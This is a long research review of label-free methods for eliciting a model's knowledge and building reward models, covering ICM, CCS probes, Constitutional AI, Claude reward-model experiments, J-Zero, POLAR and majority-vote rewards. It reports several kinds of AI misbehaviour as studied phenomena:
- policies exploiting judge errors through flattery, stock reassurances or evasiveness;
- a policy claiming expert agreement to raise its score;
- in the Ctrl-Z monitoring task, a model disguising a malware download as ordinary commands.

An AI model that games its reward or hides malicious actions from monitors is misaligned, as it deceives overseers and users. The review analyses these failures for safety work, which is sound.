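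An informal experiment gives some idea of what the search finds when no single concept dominates. In the comments under Wen and colleagues' announcement, the person who had been replicating the method described running it on a set of moral dilemmas and periodically asking the model to explain its labels. The model settled on a distinction between restraint and keeping to principles, and assertive risk-taking for a moral end. On TruthfulQA, it described one group as scientifically supported or carefully qualified claims, and the other as myths and oversimplifications. A model's explanation of its own labels is weak evidence, but a careful tone and a true claim often go together in TruthfulQA, and they won't always do so in other datasets.

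### A professor's opinion and a politician's party

Canavan and colleagues tested the objection more directly, using Llama 3.1 base models that had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. They tried zero-shot prompting, examples with random labels, and bootstrapping, which stood in for ICM. They also used probes, including CCS, the top principal component, and an "easy-to-hard" probe. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would work on harder questions. They didn't test fine-tuning or ICM itself.

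The first experiment used pairs of solutions to GSM8K maths problems, one right and one wrong. One solution in each pair was chosen at random and made to stand out, so the added feature carried no information about correctness. In one version, the prompt included the words "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the chosen solution's answer. In the others, the chosen solution had extra punctuation or a different tense.

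The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the altered punctuation, and within 2 points with the altered tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of these features. That is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so the size of the drop is the only evidence for it.

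The model may simply be relying on the professor's opinion, which is good evidence in most text because professors are usually right about school maths. Suppose the model, from its own reading, gives the first solution a 70% chance of being right and expects professors to be right 90% of the time. If the professor backs the second solution, the odds that the first is right fall from 7:3 to 7:27, or a 21% chance. This reasoning is sensible and fails here only because the researchers picked the professor's answer at random. A reward that works this way would still be a problem, because a policy could raise its score by claiming that experts agree with it.

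The next experiment used naturally occurring features in LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched political leaning better for every method except combinations of many probes built from principal components.

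Part of the problem may be that an 8-billion-parameter model probably lacks the facts needed to check whether a politician quoted an unemployment figure correctly. That would explain answers close to chance on accuracy, but not why the answers followed political leaning. A user without labels couldn't tell whether errors came from missing facts or from judging by the wrong feature.

Comments from a news site gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. The exception was bootstrapping, which had failed on the political statements. The combined probes, which had done well on those statements, failed on the comments. So no method picked out the intended feature in both datasets, and without labels nobody would have known which method to use for which dataset.

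### Training sets with few bad examples

A user without labels also doesn't know how many of the examples are good. In a search for malicious code, nearly all of them may be harmless. This should be a serious problem for CCS and similar probes because of how they normalise activations.

Suppose an activation is a single number. A true statement adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1, while ending in "Yes" adds 3 and ending in "No" subtracts 3. If half the claims are correct, the "Yes" versions have activations of 4 and 2. Subtracting their average of 3 leaves +1 and −1, which still separates true from false. But if every claim is incorrect, all the "Yes" versions have an activation of 2, and subtracting the average leaves zero. The same happens to the "No" versions, so normalisation removes the signal for truth along with the effect of the final word.

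The GSM8K results only partly matched this reasoning. When all the solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and the principal-component probe did much worse than with a balanced set. When all of them were incorrect, both did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. This surprised Canavan and colleagues. One possible reason is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, so some of the signal remains.

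The researchers then tried a more realistic task called Ctrl-Z, in which the model reads ten computer commands and judges whether they look suspicious. In the malicious sequences, GPT-4o mini tried to download and run a dummy malware file while appearing to do an ordinary job. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them had an AUC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use those examples, had an AUC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

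Scores on this task were already low with balanced training data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so a method that sorted by length would have learned almost nothing about safety.

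The printed prompt uses the special markers of a chat format, which a base model hasn't been trained to follow, and this may have lowered these scores. But 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one command written by a weaker model, and none of the malicious ones did, so a method could have gained some accuracy by recognising the weaker model's style.

### Confidence where there is no right answer

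Some questions have no correct answer, or none the model could know, and a good judge should give them a score near the middle. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They used the 70-billion-parameter model and measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the maths:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

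G stands for the scores on maths solutions and P for the scores on political claims. If every political claim got a score equal to the maths average, the result would be 100%. If the two sets of scores had the same distribution, it would be 50%.

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that did well on the maths. If a method's average score was the same for political and maths claims, a result below 60% means that its political scores were at least 82% as spread out as its maths scores. CCS failed differently. It separated political claims from maths claims instead of correct claims from incorrect ones.

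Bootstrapping was accurate on the maths but just as confident about politics, where Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. The prompt may have encouraged this because it ended with "I think this claim is", and people who write about gun laws usually have a firm opinion. A confident verdict can be a good prediction of what such a writer would put next, even if the question has no factual answer.

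### Two attempted remedies

One remedy is to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some track the truth. Canavan and colleagues used up to 256 random directions or principal components. In one version, they added probes one at a time, reversing a probe's answers if it agreed with the ensemble so far on half the examples or fewer. This may reduce random errors, but if most probes respond to political leaning, combining them will strengthen that signal too.

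The other remedy adds labels from an easy task, comparing numbers. The researchers either trained one probe on the CCS loss and these labels together, or weighted each probe in an ensemble by its accuracy on the comparisons. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. A program can generate these labels, but the method still relies on correct answers, so it is no longer strictly label-free.

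Both remedies helped only some of the time. The ensembles of principal components resisted political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity in the news comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, the version weighted by number comparisons was mediocre at the maths itself. The researchers also tried two other adjustments on the professor problem. Normalising clusters of examples separately made no appreciable difference, and giving every probe's scores the same spread made the ensembles worse.

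Labels on easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, can rule out a feature like length, because length doesn't predict the answers. They are less useful for ruling out a feature like "what an educated person would say", which gives the right answer to every easy question.

### Judging quality or predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. Its developers add a "reporter", a component meant to answer questions about what is really happening in the vault. They train the reporter on simple situations, where people can work out the right answer from the video.

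Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" finds the answer in the system's own understanding of events and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator, and any labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

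A language model that judges text can fail in the same way, by predicting whether a typical reader would call an answer good instead of judging whether it is good. The two usually match for a short answer that readers can check. They differ when readers can't find the flaw, as in a long proof with a subtle gap, or when most readers share a mistaken belief.

Agreement with human labels can't show whether a model is judging quality or predicting what people would say. Suppose readers label 100 proofs and miss the error in 10 of them. A judge that perfectly predicts the readers scores 100% against their labels, while one that is always right about the proofs scores 90%. Without those 10 proofs, both score 100%. The same problem arises in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Fine-tuning on ICM's labels did slightly better than fine-tuning on human annotations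 for three models, but the test labels were also human annotations. A model that only predicted people's moral opinions could have produced the same result.

Label-free methods don't train on the readers' verdicts, but base models have already learned to predict what people write. *Truthful AI* (2021) describes GPT-3 repeating the myth that people use only 10% of their brain when asked how much they use. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that an unsupervised probe might also pick up how widely people hold a belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would think. Farquhar and colleagues proved that many features fit the CCS loss equally well, so a CCS probe could find either of these.

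To tell the two kinds of judge apart, researchers need questions that most people get wrong but that researchers can still grade. TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, comes close. ICM's high accuracy there suggests that the model wasn't just predicting what the average person would say, although the leak in the consistency rule makes the result hard to trust. But a model could also do well by predicting what a fact-checker would write, because people have debunked most of these misconceptions many times in print.

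Spotting which blog post a man wrote is better evidence, because models given ICM's labels scored about 20 points higher than Wen and colleagues' annotators. A model that only predicted people's guesses should have scored much closer to the annotators. However, bloggers often say who they are, so pretraining text contains many true answers to this question. There is no equivalent record of which of two essays is actually better, only of what people thought of them.

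In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained chat models to play historical figures such as Darwin. They then used probes trained on labelled data to score claims that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers raised the score for these outdated claims by only 0.05, to 0.43, while statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. The model played the character convincingly, so it seems to keep what a character would say at least partly separate, internally, from what is true.

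That supports the hope that the right feature exists, but not the hope that a method could find it without labels. The probe also may not measure truth. Its training labels came from facts people agree on today, so it could equally be tracking what well-informed modern people believe.

### Testing the defence

Defenders of label-free methods can point out that the prompt names the concept, so the model doesn't have to guess what the user wants. The best evidence for this comes from Mahbub and colleagues, who named a type of user in the prompt, such as one who likes direct, fact-first answers, and used ICM to label which of two responses that user would prefer. A chat model given those labels as examples was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% when given real labels. Naming a type of user can therefore change which standard the labels follow.

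On the survey that compared countries, ICM's labels helped a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. In Canavan and colleagues' experiments, most methods followed political leaning even though the prompt plainly asked for factual accuracy. A prompt seems to work best when it asks for a viewpoint the model already represents well. The word "better" alone doesn't specify whose viewpoint to use.

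Stronger models might represent the intended concept more clearly. ICM came closer to golden labels on TruthfulQA with the larger Llama model, which gives this idea some support. Canavan and colleagues ran all their tests of competing features on the 8-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026, so a current model might be much less affected by political leaning. But the larger Llama model was still overconfident about politics. A stronger model should also be better at predicting what people believe, which would make the human simulator more accurate.

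The strongest argument for these methods is that human labels also contain errors. On the blog posts, the annotators' labels for the training examples were perfectly consistent but only 53.8% accurate, barely better than guessing. Wen and colleagues found that prompting a model with those labels did not get it to perform as well as it could. So when people are bad at a task, a label-free method can be the better choice even if it sometimes follows the wrong feature.

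This defence is weaker on questions where the model shares people's errors, which is likely to happen because it learned from human writing. Replacing the annotators gains nothing on those questions. Shrivastava and colleagues say there is no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge, since some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong.

### Why a failure can go unnoticed

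A developer who checked a judge's accuracy against correct labels would discover if it was following political leaning. The obvious checks that don't require correct labels are unreliable. ICM's own score could be high for labels based on political leaning, because those labels can predict one another very well. Comparing several methods doesn't help much either, because nearly all of them followed political leaning on LIAR. A developer would probably have found that they broadly agreed and become more confident in the wrong answer.

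Good benchmark results are only partly reassuring, because benchmarks cover questions that people can already answer. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using these methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. There are no labelled examples of this, so a faulty detector could keep reporting no problems until something went badly wrong.

Developers can look for these failures before they cause problems. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the misleading features they expect, and Wen and colleagues say that people should still check whether a model interprets a written principle as intended. A developer could also plant examples with known answers, such as a proof with a hidden mistake, to detect a judge that approves the proof because most readers would. This works only for mistakes that somebody knows how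 to make on purpose, and it misses any false belief that the developers themselves share.

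## Training reward models and assistants on a model's own labels

Labels have to go through two more rounds of training before they affect how an assistant behaves. The full route has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompts, without any record of which is better.
2. Use a base model to label the pairs.
3. Train a reward model on those labels.
4. Train a policy to score well with that reward model.

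Training a reward model on the labels, and then a policy on that reward model, can lose accuracy or magnify a mistake at each step. If the labels mildly favour flattering answers, the reward model will probably learn to favour them too, and reinforcement learning may then produce a policy that flatters everyone.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) followed most of this approach in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without asking people to judge which responses were harmful.

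"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" started with an assistant trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. The researchers gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then had it criticise and rewrite its answers according to written principles. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and had the new model write two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model chose the less harmful response. One of its instructions was to pick the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

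In the main version, the feedback model was a base model. Its prompt included a few pre-written examples of the task, and the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as its verdict. This gave them 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. They mixed these with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both. People supplied about 43% of the labels, and the researchers had also used human feedback to train the assistant that wrote the first answers and the rewrites.

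To check that pretrained models could do this job, Bai and colleagues tested them on 438 comparisons. About half came from a set that Askell and colleagues had written a year earlier. Models could already pick the better response in well over 90% of those. The other 217 were harder and mostly concerned subtle kinds of harm. Accuracy rose with model size, and larger models did significantly better when they could reason in writing first. Reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels were still more accurate, but the trend suggested that pretrained models with more than 52 billion parameters would catch up. For the version with written reasoning, the researchers took their training labels from the helpful assistant because it reasoned better than the base model, so those labels depend on human feedback.

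Training on the feedback model's probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 60% trains the reward model toward a gap of 0.41 between the two responses' scores, while a label of 99% trains it toward a gap of 4.6. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning, it usually ended with a firm choice, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. The policy then learned to give extreme responses, until the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%.

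Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasive refusal when both were harmless, while the older human labels came from a period when workers tended to reward evasion. Part of the new method's advantage is that rewriting a principle is faster than collecting new labels.

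### The first Claude experiment

Wen and colleagues removed human preference labels altogether. They published two versions of this work, with different models and results.

In the first version, from June 2025, the researchers used ICM, their search for mutually predictable labels, with Claude 3 Haiku. They had nearly 400,000 response pairs from the data used for the public Claude 3.5 Haiku, and ICM labelled only about 6,000 of them (about 1.5%). They trained a preliminary reward model on these, used it to label the rest, and trained the final reward model on all the pairs.

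On RewardBench, the final unsupervised reward model scored 75.0%, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on the production human labels. The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model for 20,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt that the reward model scores. The reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two assistants' responses and, 60% of the time, gave the higher score to the assistant trained with the unsupervised one.

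Both assistants were far behind the public Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. If these win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the public model would beat the unsupervised assistant about 88% of the time. Wen and colleagues expected a large gap because the public model was trained much longer on much more data. Its reward model was also built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while theirs was built on the older Claude 3 Haiku, a choice they call an oversight. The experiment therefore compares two lightly trained assistants, and the effect of human labels might be larger or smaller in a full training run.

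### Fine-tuning in place of long prompts

One example from an assistant's training data can take thousands of tokens. At 2,000 tokens each, 5,000 examples would need a prompt of 10 million tokens, so the original ICM was impractical for the next Claude experiments.

Wen and colleagues therefore used the larger-scale version, which splits the data into folds and relabels each fold with a model fine-tuned on the others. Leaving out one example at a time would require fine-tuning 5,000 models. With ten folds of 500 examples, each round requires ten models, each fine-tuned on 4,500 examples, and they can train in parallel.

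Examples that share a consistency rule always go in the same fold. Otherwise, the model labelling "A beats B" might have just been trained on the old label for "B beats A". It could then give the opposite label without judging the responses.

The algorithm as printed has a similar leak. After each round, it trains a shared model on all the new labels and starts the next round from that model. From the second round on, each fold's model has therefore already been trained on the labels it is supposed to predict, which could make early mistakes harder to correct. Starting every round from the original base model would avoid this.

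### Reward models and an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet

With this variant, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 512 and 5,000 unlabelled pairs. These are their average accuracies on RewardBench:

| Pairs labelled by ICM | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Reward models trained on 5,000 of ICM's labels beat those trained on 512 human labels, by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. The models trained on ICM's labels had about ten times as many pairs, which is fair if unlabelled pairs are plentiful and expert labels are scarce. The models trained on human labels scored about 0.54 to 0.60 for Haiku and 0.73 to 0.75 for Sonnet, depending on whether those percentages are percentage points or relative gains. In a rough comparison at 512 pairs each, ICM's labels seem to have been better than human labels for Haiku and about as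 good for Sonnet.

With 5,000 human labels, ICM was still slightly ahead for Haiku, but human labels did better on average for Sonnet. The difference was clearest on two difficult parts of the test, Chat-hard and Math-debiased, where most of the reward models were close to chance but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. Sonnet, the stronger model, gained more from good labels even though it should have had more knowledge to elicit. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to do better once models are far better than people at the tasks in question.

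The researchers then trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet for 250,000 episodes of maths, coding and instruction following. One used the unsupervised reward model and the other a reward model trained on production human labels. On prompts from RewardBench, the two assistants scored about the same on average. The unsupervised one scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code, perhaps because the human labels were especially good for problems with definite answers. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on the chat prompts.

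A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants, so the evaluation still relied on human-derived judgement, and equal scores don't show that people would like the two assistants equally. The same developer made the scorer and the assistants, so they may share some inherited preferences that users don't have. The unsupervised assistant did best on chat, which is a little worrying because that is where a pleasing style can most easily hide a weak answer.

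In Anthropic's summary, Wen and colleagues say that people still have to write the task description or principles, because ICM gives limited control over how the model behaves. They suggest combining ICM with Constitutional AI by using it to label which of two responses follows each principle more closely.

### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (January 2026) applied the same approach to ethics. It first tested ICM's labels on three benchmarks, using four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

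The first benchmark was Norm Bank, a collection of everyday judgements such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On a sample of 2,024 of these judgements, ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time. On ETHICS, which covers several moral frameworks, ICM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67% to 96% on common-sense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions about which of two events is more pleasant.

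The third benchmark tests whether a model affirms 38 human rights for each of 213 groups of people. The base models misjudged 12.0% of the statements when asked directly, while 4.1% of ICM's labels were wrong. This improvement may be weaker evidence of moral judgment than it seems, because ICM favours labels that follow a simple pattern, and the test rewards one such pattern, giving the same answer for every group.

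To build the reward model, the researchers used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples, trained a Mistral-based model on them, and had that model label the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples. The final reward model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate on held-out examples, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels. ICM's labels on the 4,000 examples were more accurate, so some accuracy may have been lost in the later steps, though the two figures come from different examples.

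The policy trained with this reward model for 10,000 episodes won 71.7% of its comparisons with a policy trained with the human-supervised reward model. It would be odd for a reward model that was no more accurate to produce such a clear winner. The paper doesn't say who or what judged the comparisons. If the unsupervised reward model was the judge, the policy trained with it should win, because that policy learned to score well with it. The results section of the conference version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* leaves this experiment out. I would give the 71.7% very little weight without knowing the judge.

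### Why an accurate judge can give a bad reward

A short calculation shows how strongly a policy can exploit a small error in its judge. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, give the standard formula for the best policy under a reward r and a penalty of strength β on drift from the initial model:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_initial(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

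Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains a reassuring stock phrase, that the reward model scores these responses 1 point too high, and that all responses are otherwise equally good. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(10), or about 22,000. The odds go from 1:999 to about 22:1, so the phrase appears in 96% of responses.

This flaw would barely change the judge's accuracy on a benchmark built from the initial model's responses. Only about 0.2% of the pairs would have the phrase in just one response, so the flaw could lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Optimisation exposes the judge's errors because it makes whatever the judge overrates more common, however rare it was at first.

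Bai and colleagues saw something very similar in Constitutional AI. When they trained for too long, the policy could become overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. In one example, the assistant correctly rejects the claim that white people are superior, then tells the user they are valued exactly as they are and offers to listen. These reassurances are harmless, so a model asked to judge only harm has no basis for marking them down.

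The researchers don't report how often this happened. They reduced it by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction, and they found that using 16 principles instead of one made the reward more robust. But they could make these changes only because someone had read the outputs and noticed the problem. Noticing it would be much harder if the policy were exploiting an error that both the judge and readers make.

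Human labels do not prevent this kind of failure. In the same experiments, crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings of the assistant trained on human labels fell during the later stages of reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suspect that the assistant was becoming increasingly evasive, which its reward model had learned to score highly.

In a comparison of reward models, Dou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with InternLM2-Reward-20B, a conventional reward model that learned from preference labels. Llama's average score on general chat tasks rose from 15.6 to 26.5, but its coding score fell from 70.7 to 58.6, a loss that the chat results alone would not have revealed.

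### Retraining the judge as the policy improves

A frozen judge can also fail by becoming too weak to tell the policy's responses apart. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *J-Zero* by training three models together: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them, and a Judge that scores the answers. The Solver's reward is the Judge's score. The Challenger gets more reward when the Solver scores badly, and a penalty for repeating tasks.

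After each round, the researchers retrain the Judge. They don't use its own verdicts as labels, since this could reinforce its biases. They instead construct pairs in which one answer should be better because of how the models produced it:

- The Solver and the Challenger answer the same task, and the Solver's answer counts as better, because only the Solver has trained to answer tasks.
- The Challenger breaks a task into smaller parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the Solver's single attempt at the whole task.

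The second kind of pair can show the Judge answers better than the Solver's usual ones. Without such examples, the Judge might never learn to recognise an improvement.

The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, first on tasks with checkable answers and instructions, then on open-ended tasks that other language models graded:

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
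| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Retrained Judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The versions with a frozen Judge and a retrained Judge were close for three rounds. The policy trained with the frozen Judge then stopped improving, while the other improved through all ten rounds. Two earlier self-training methods, one of which rewards agreement among the model's own answers, peaked in the second round and then declined. Retraining the Judge accounts for about 18% of the total gain on checkable tasks and 40% on open-ended ones. The gains were much smaller with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose overall average rose from 30.6 to 31.7.

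Most of the improvement therefore came with the original Judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preference data. Chu and colleagues say their method uses zero data, but this is true only of the training loop, because the initial standard of quality came from that reward model rather than from a base model.

The constructed labels were also unreliable at first. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with 87.9% of the first-round labels that favoured the Solver over the Challenger, but with only 21.1% of those that favoured the combined answer. The researchers used equal numbers of each, so about 54.5% of the labels were right by this standard, little better than chance. By later rounds, agreement had risen to roughly 70% to 80% for the combined-answer labels and fallen to about 66% for the Solver labels.

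Despite this poor start, the Judge improved on an independent test, RM-Bench. Its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% overall, and from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hard pairs, where the worse response has the more polished style. The gain on hard pairs is encouraging because a policy could exploit a judge's preference for polish.

The training is still partly circular, even though the labels don't come from the Judge's verdicts, because the Solver was trained to score well with the Judge. If it has learned to exploit the Judge by flattering the user, its flattering answer will still be labeled better than the Challenger's plain one, and training on that label will make the Judge favor flattery even more. The combined answers might counteract this, because they are labeled better than the Solver's ordinary answer. But they might not, since the Solver also wrote their parts.

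### Extra pretraining for the reward model

In POLAR, Dou and colleagues give a base model another stage of pretraining designed for reward models, rather than trying to elicit a sense of quality from an ordinary base model. This stage trains it to recognise whether two texts came from the same model.

They take the beginning of a text, have one language model continue it twice, and have another continue it once. With A₁ and A₂ from the first model and B from the second, the reward model learns to give the pair (A₁, A₂) a higher score than (A₁, B). The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry one:

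loss = −log sigmoid(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B))

This method needs no human labels, because the researchers know which model wrote each text. They used 184 models and training checkpoints to produce 3.6 trillion tokens of text. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took about a week on 912 graphics processors.

This objective does not favour good writing. If A₁ is nonsense, the reward model should score similar nonsense higher than good writing. POLAR therefore needs people or other models to supply the standard of quality at two stages. After the extra pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned it on 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that company staff had ranked from best to worst. During reinforcement learning, every prompt comes with a reference response written by a person or a strong model, and the policy gets a higher reward when its own response is closer to the reference.

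POLAR is thus much less independent of external labels than ICM, but its ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, are useful here. The researchers trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct with different versions of the 7-billion-parameter reward model and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks:

| Reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only | 59.7 |
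| Human rankings and references | 60.8 |
| Human rankings, references and extra pretraining | 63.2 |

The extra pretraining accounts for about 36% of the total gain, which suggests that ordinary pretraining had not given the model everything required for a good reward.

Dou and colleagues found that the versions without extra pretraining were clearly worse as rewards but still competitive at predicting pairwise human preferences. POLAR's versions with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters also did about equally well on preference pairs, so pairwise accuracy gave little reason to choose the larger one, even though it was the better reward. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the larger version raised its average score from 47.4 to 56.3, while training with the smaller one raised it to 52.7.

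## Rewarding a model for confidence or agreement with itself

Most of the methods so far have a model judge a response. In 2025, several groups instead rewarded a model for being certain of what it wrote, or for reaching the same answer each time it tried a question. These rewards are easy to compute and need no labels, but they don't measure whether an answer is right.

### Three confidence rewards

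The simplest is the majority vote. The model answers a question several times, a program extracts the final answer from each response, and

r(y) = 1 if response y gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) uses a softer version, in which a response's reward is the share of responses that mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers a maths question eight times, and five of the answers are alike:

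| Answer | Responses | Majority-vote reward | Share reward | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.625 | +0.77 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.29 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | −1.29 |

The last column shows how GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in most of these experiments, would use the majority-vote reward. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the eight responses (0.625) from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.48). Training then makes responses with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if that answer is 15, training makes the model less likely to give it.

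The other two rewards use the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out these are:

H = −Σ p_j log p_j

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. The entropy reward is minus the average of H over the response, so it is highest when the model is nearly sure of each next token. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead used self-certainty, which measures how far the probabilities are from being equal:

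self-certainty = average over positions of [−(1/V) Σ log(V × p_j)]

where V is the size of the vocabulary.

Entropy and self-certainty can rank the same predictions differently. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If two tokens have probabilities of 50% and 49.8% and the others 0.1% each, the entropy rises to 0.71, which lowers the entropy reward, but self-certainty rises to 2.42. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens, and it can be high even when the model is undecided between two plausible ones.

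### When the most common answer is right

Majority voting works if the model's mistakes are scattered. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers. The right answer is the most common, so training the model towards its most common answer can raise accuracy on that question from 40% to nearly 100%. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the same training lowers accuracy from 40% to nearly zero.

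He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the size of the effect. If p is the probability of the most common answer and β is the strength of the usual penalty on drift, the best policy for one round of rewards gives that answer a probability of

p_new = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 1, the probability of the answer 12 in the example would rise from 63% to 82%, then 92%, then 97% over three rounds, while the probability of 15 would fall from 25% to 2%. Real training moves the probabilities only part of this way in each round. If the same answer stays the most common and each update makes it more likely, the policy eventually gives that answer every time.

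Accuracy then ends up equal to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was right. Suppose there are 100 questions of two kinds. On the first kind, the model gives the right answer half the time, more often than any other answer. On the second, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer more often. If 60 questions are of the first kind, training raises accuracy from 38% to 60%. If only 20 are, accuracy falls from 26% to 20%. The reward rises in both cases, so a developer without labels couldn't tell whether accuracy had risen or fallen.

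Drawing more responses helps only a little. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a majority vote can be wrong because the sample is small or because the model's most common answer is wrong. A larger sample fixes the first kind of error but makes the second more consistent. The second kind is also more likely on hard questions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the right answer is often not the most frequent one in complex reasoning. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check because a popular wrong answer can otherwise gain votes in every round.

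These rewards sharpen the model, much as a log-probability reward does. Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that sharpening teaches a model to give on its first try the response it would otherwise find by sampling many and picking the one it rates highest. This helps only if the model already produces good responses fairly often and rates them above its bad ones.

### Results on maths and code

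Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models by majority vote on the test questions themselves, without the answers. They drew 64 responses to each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
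| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

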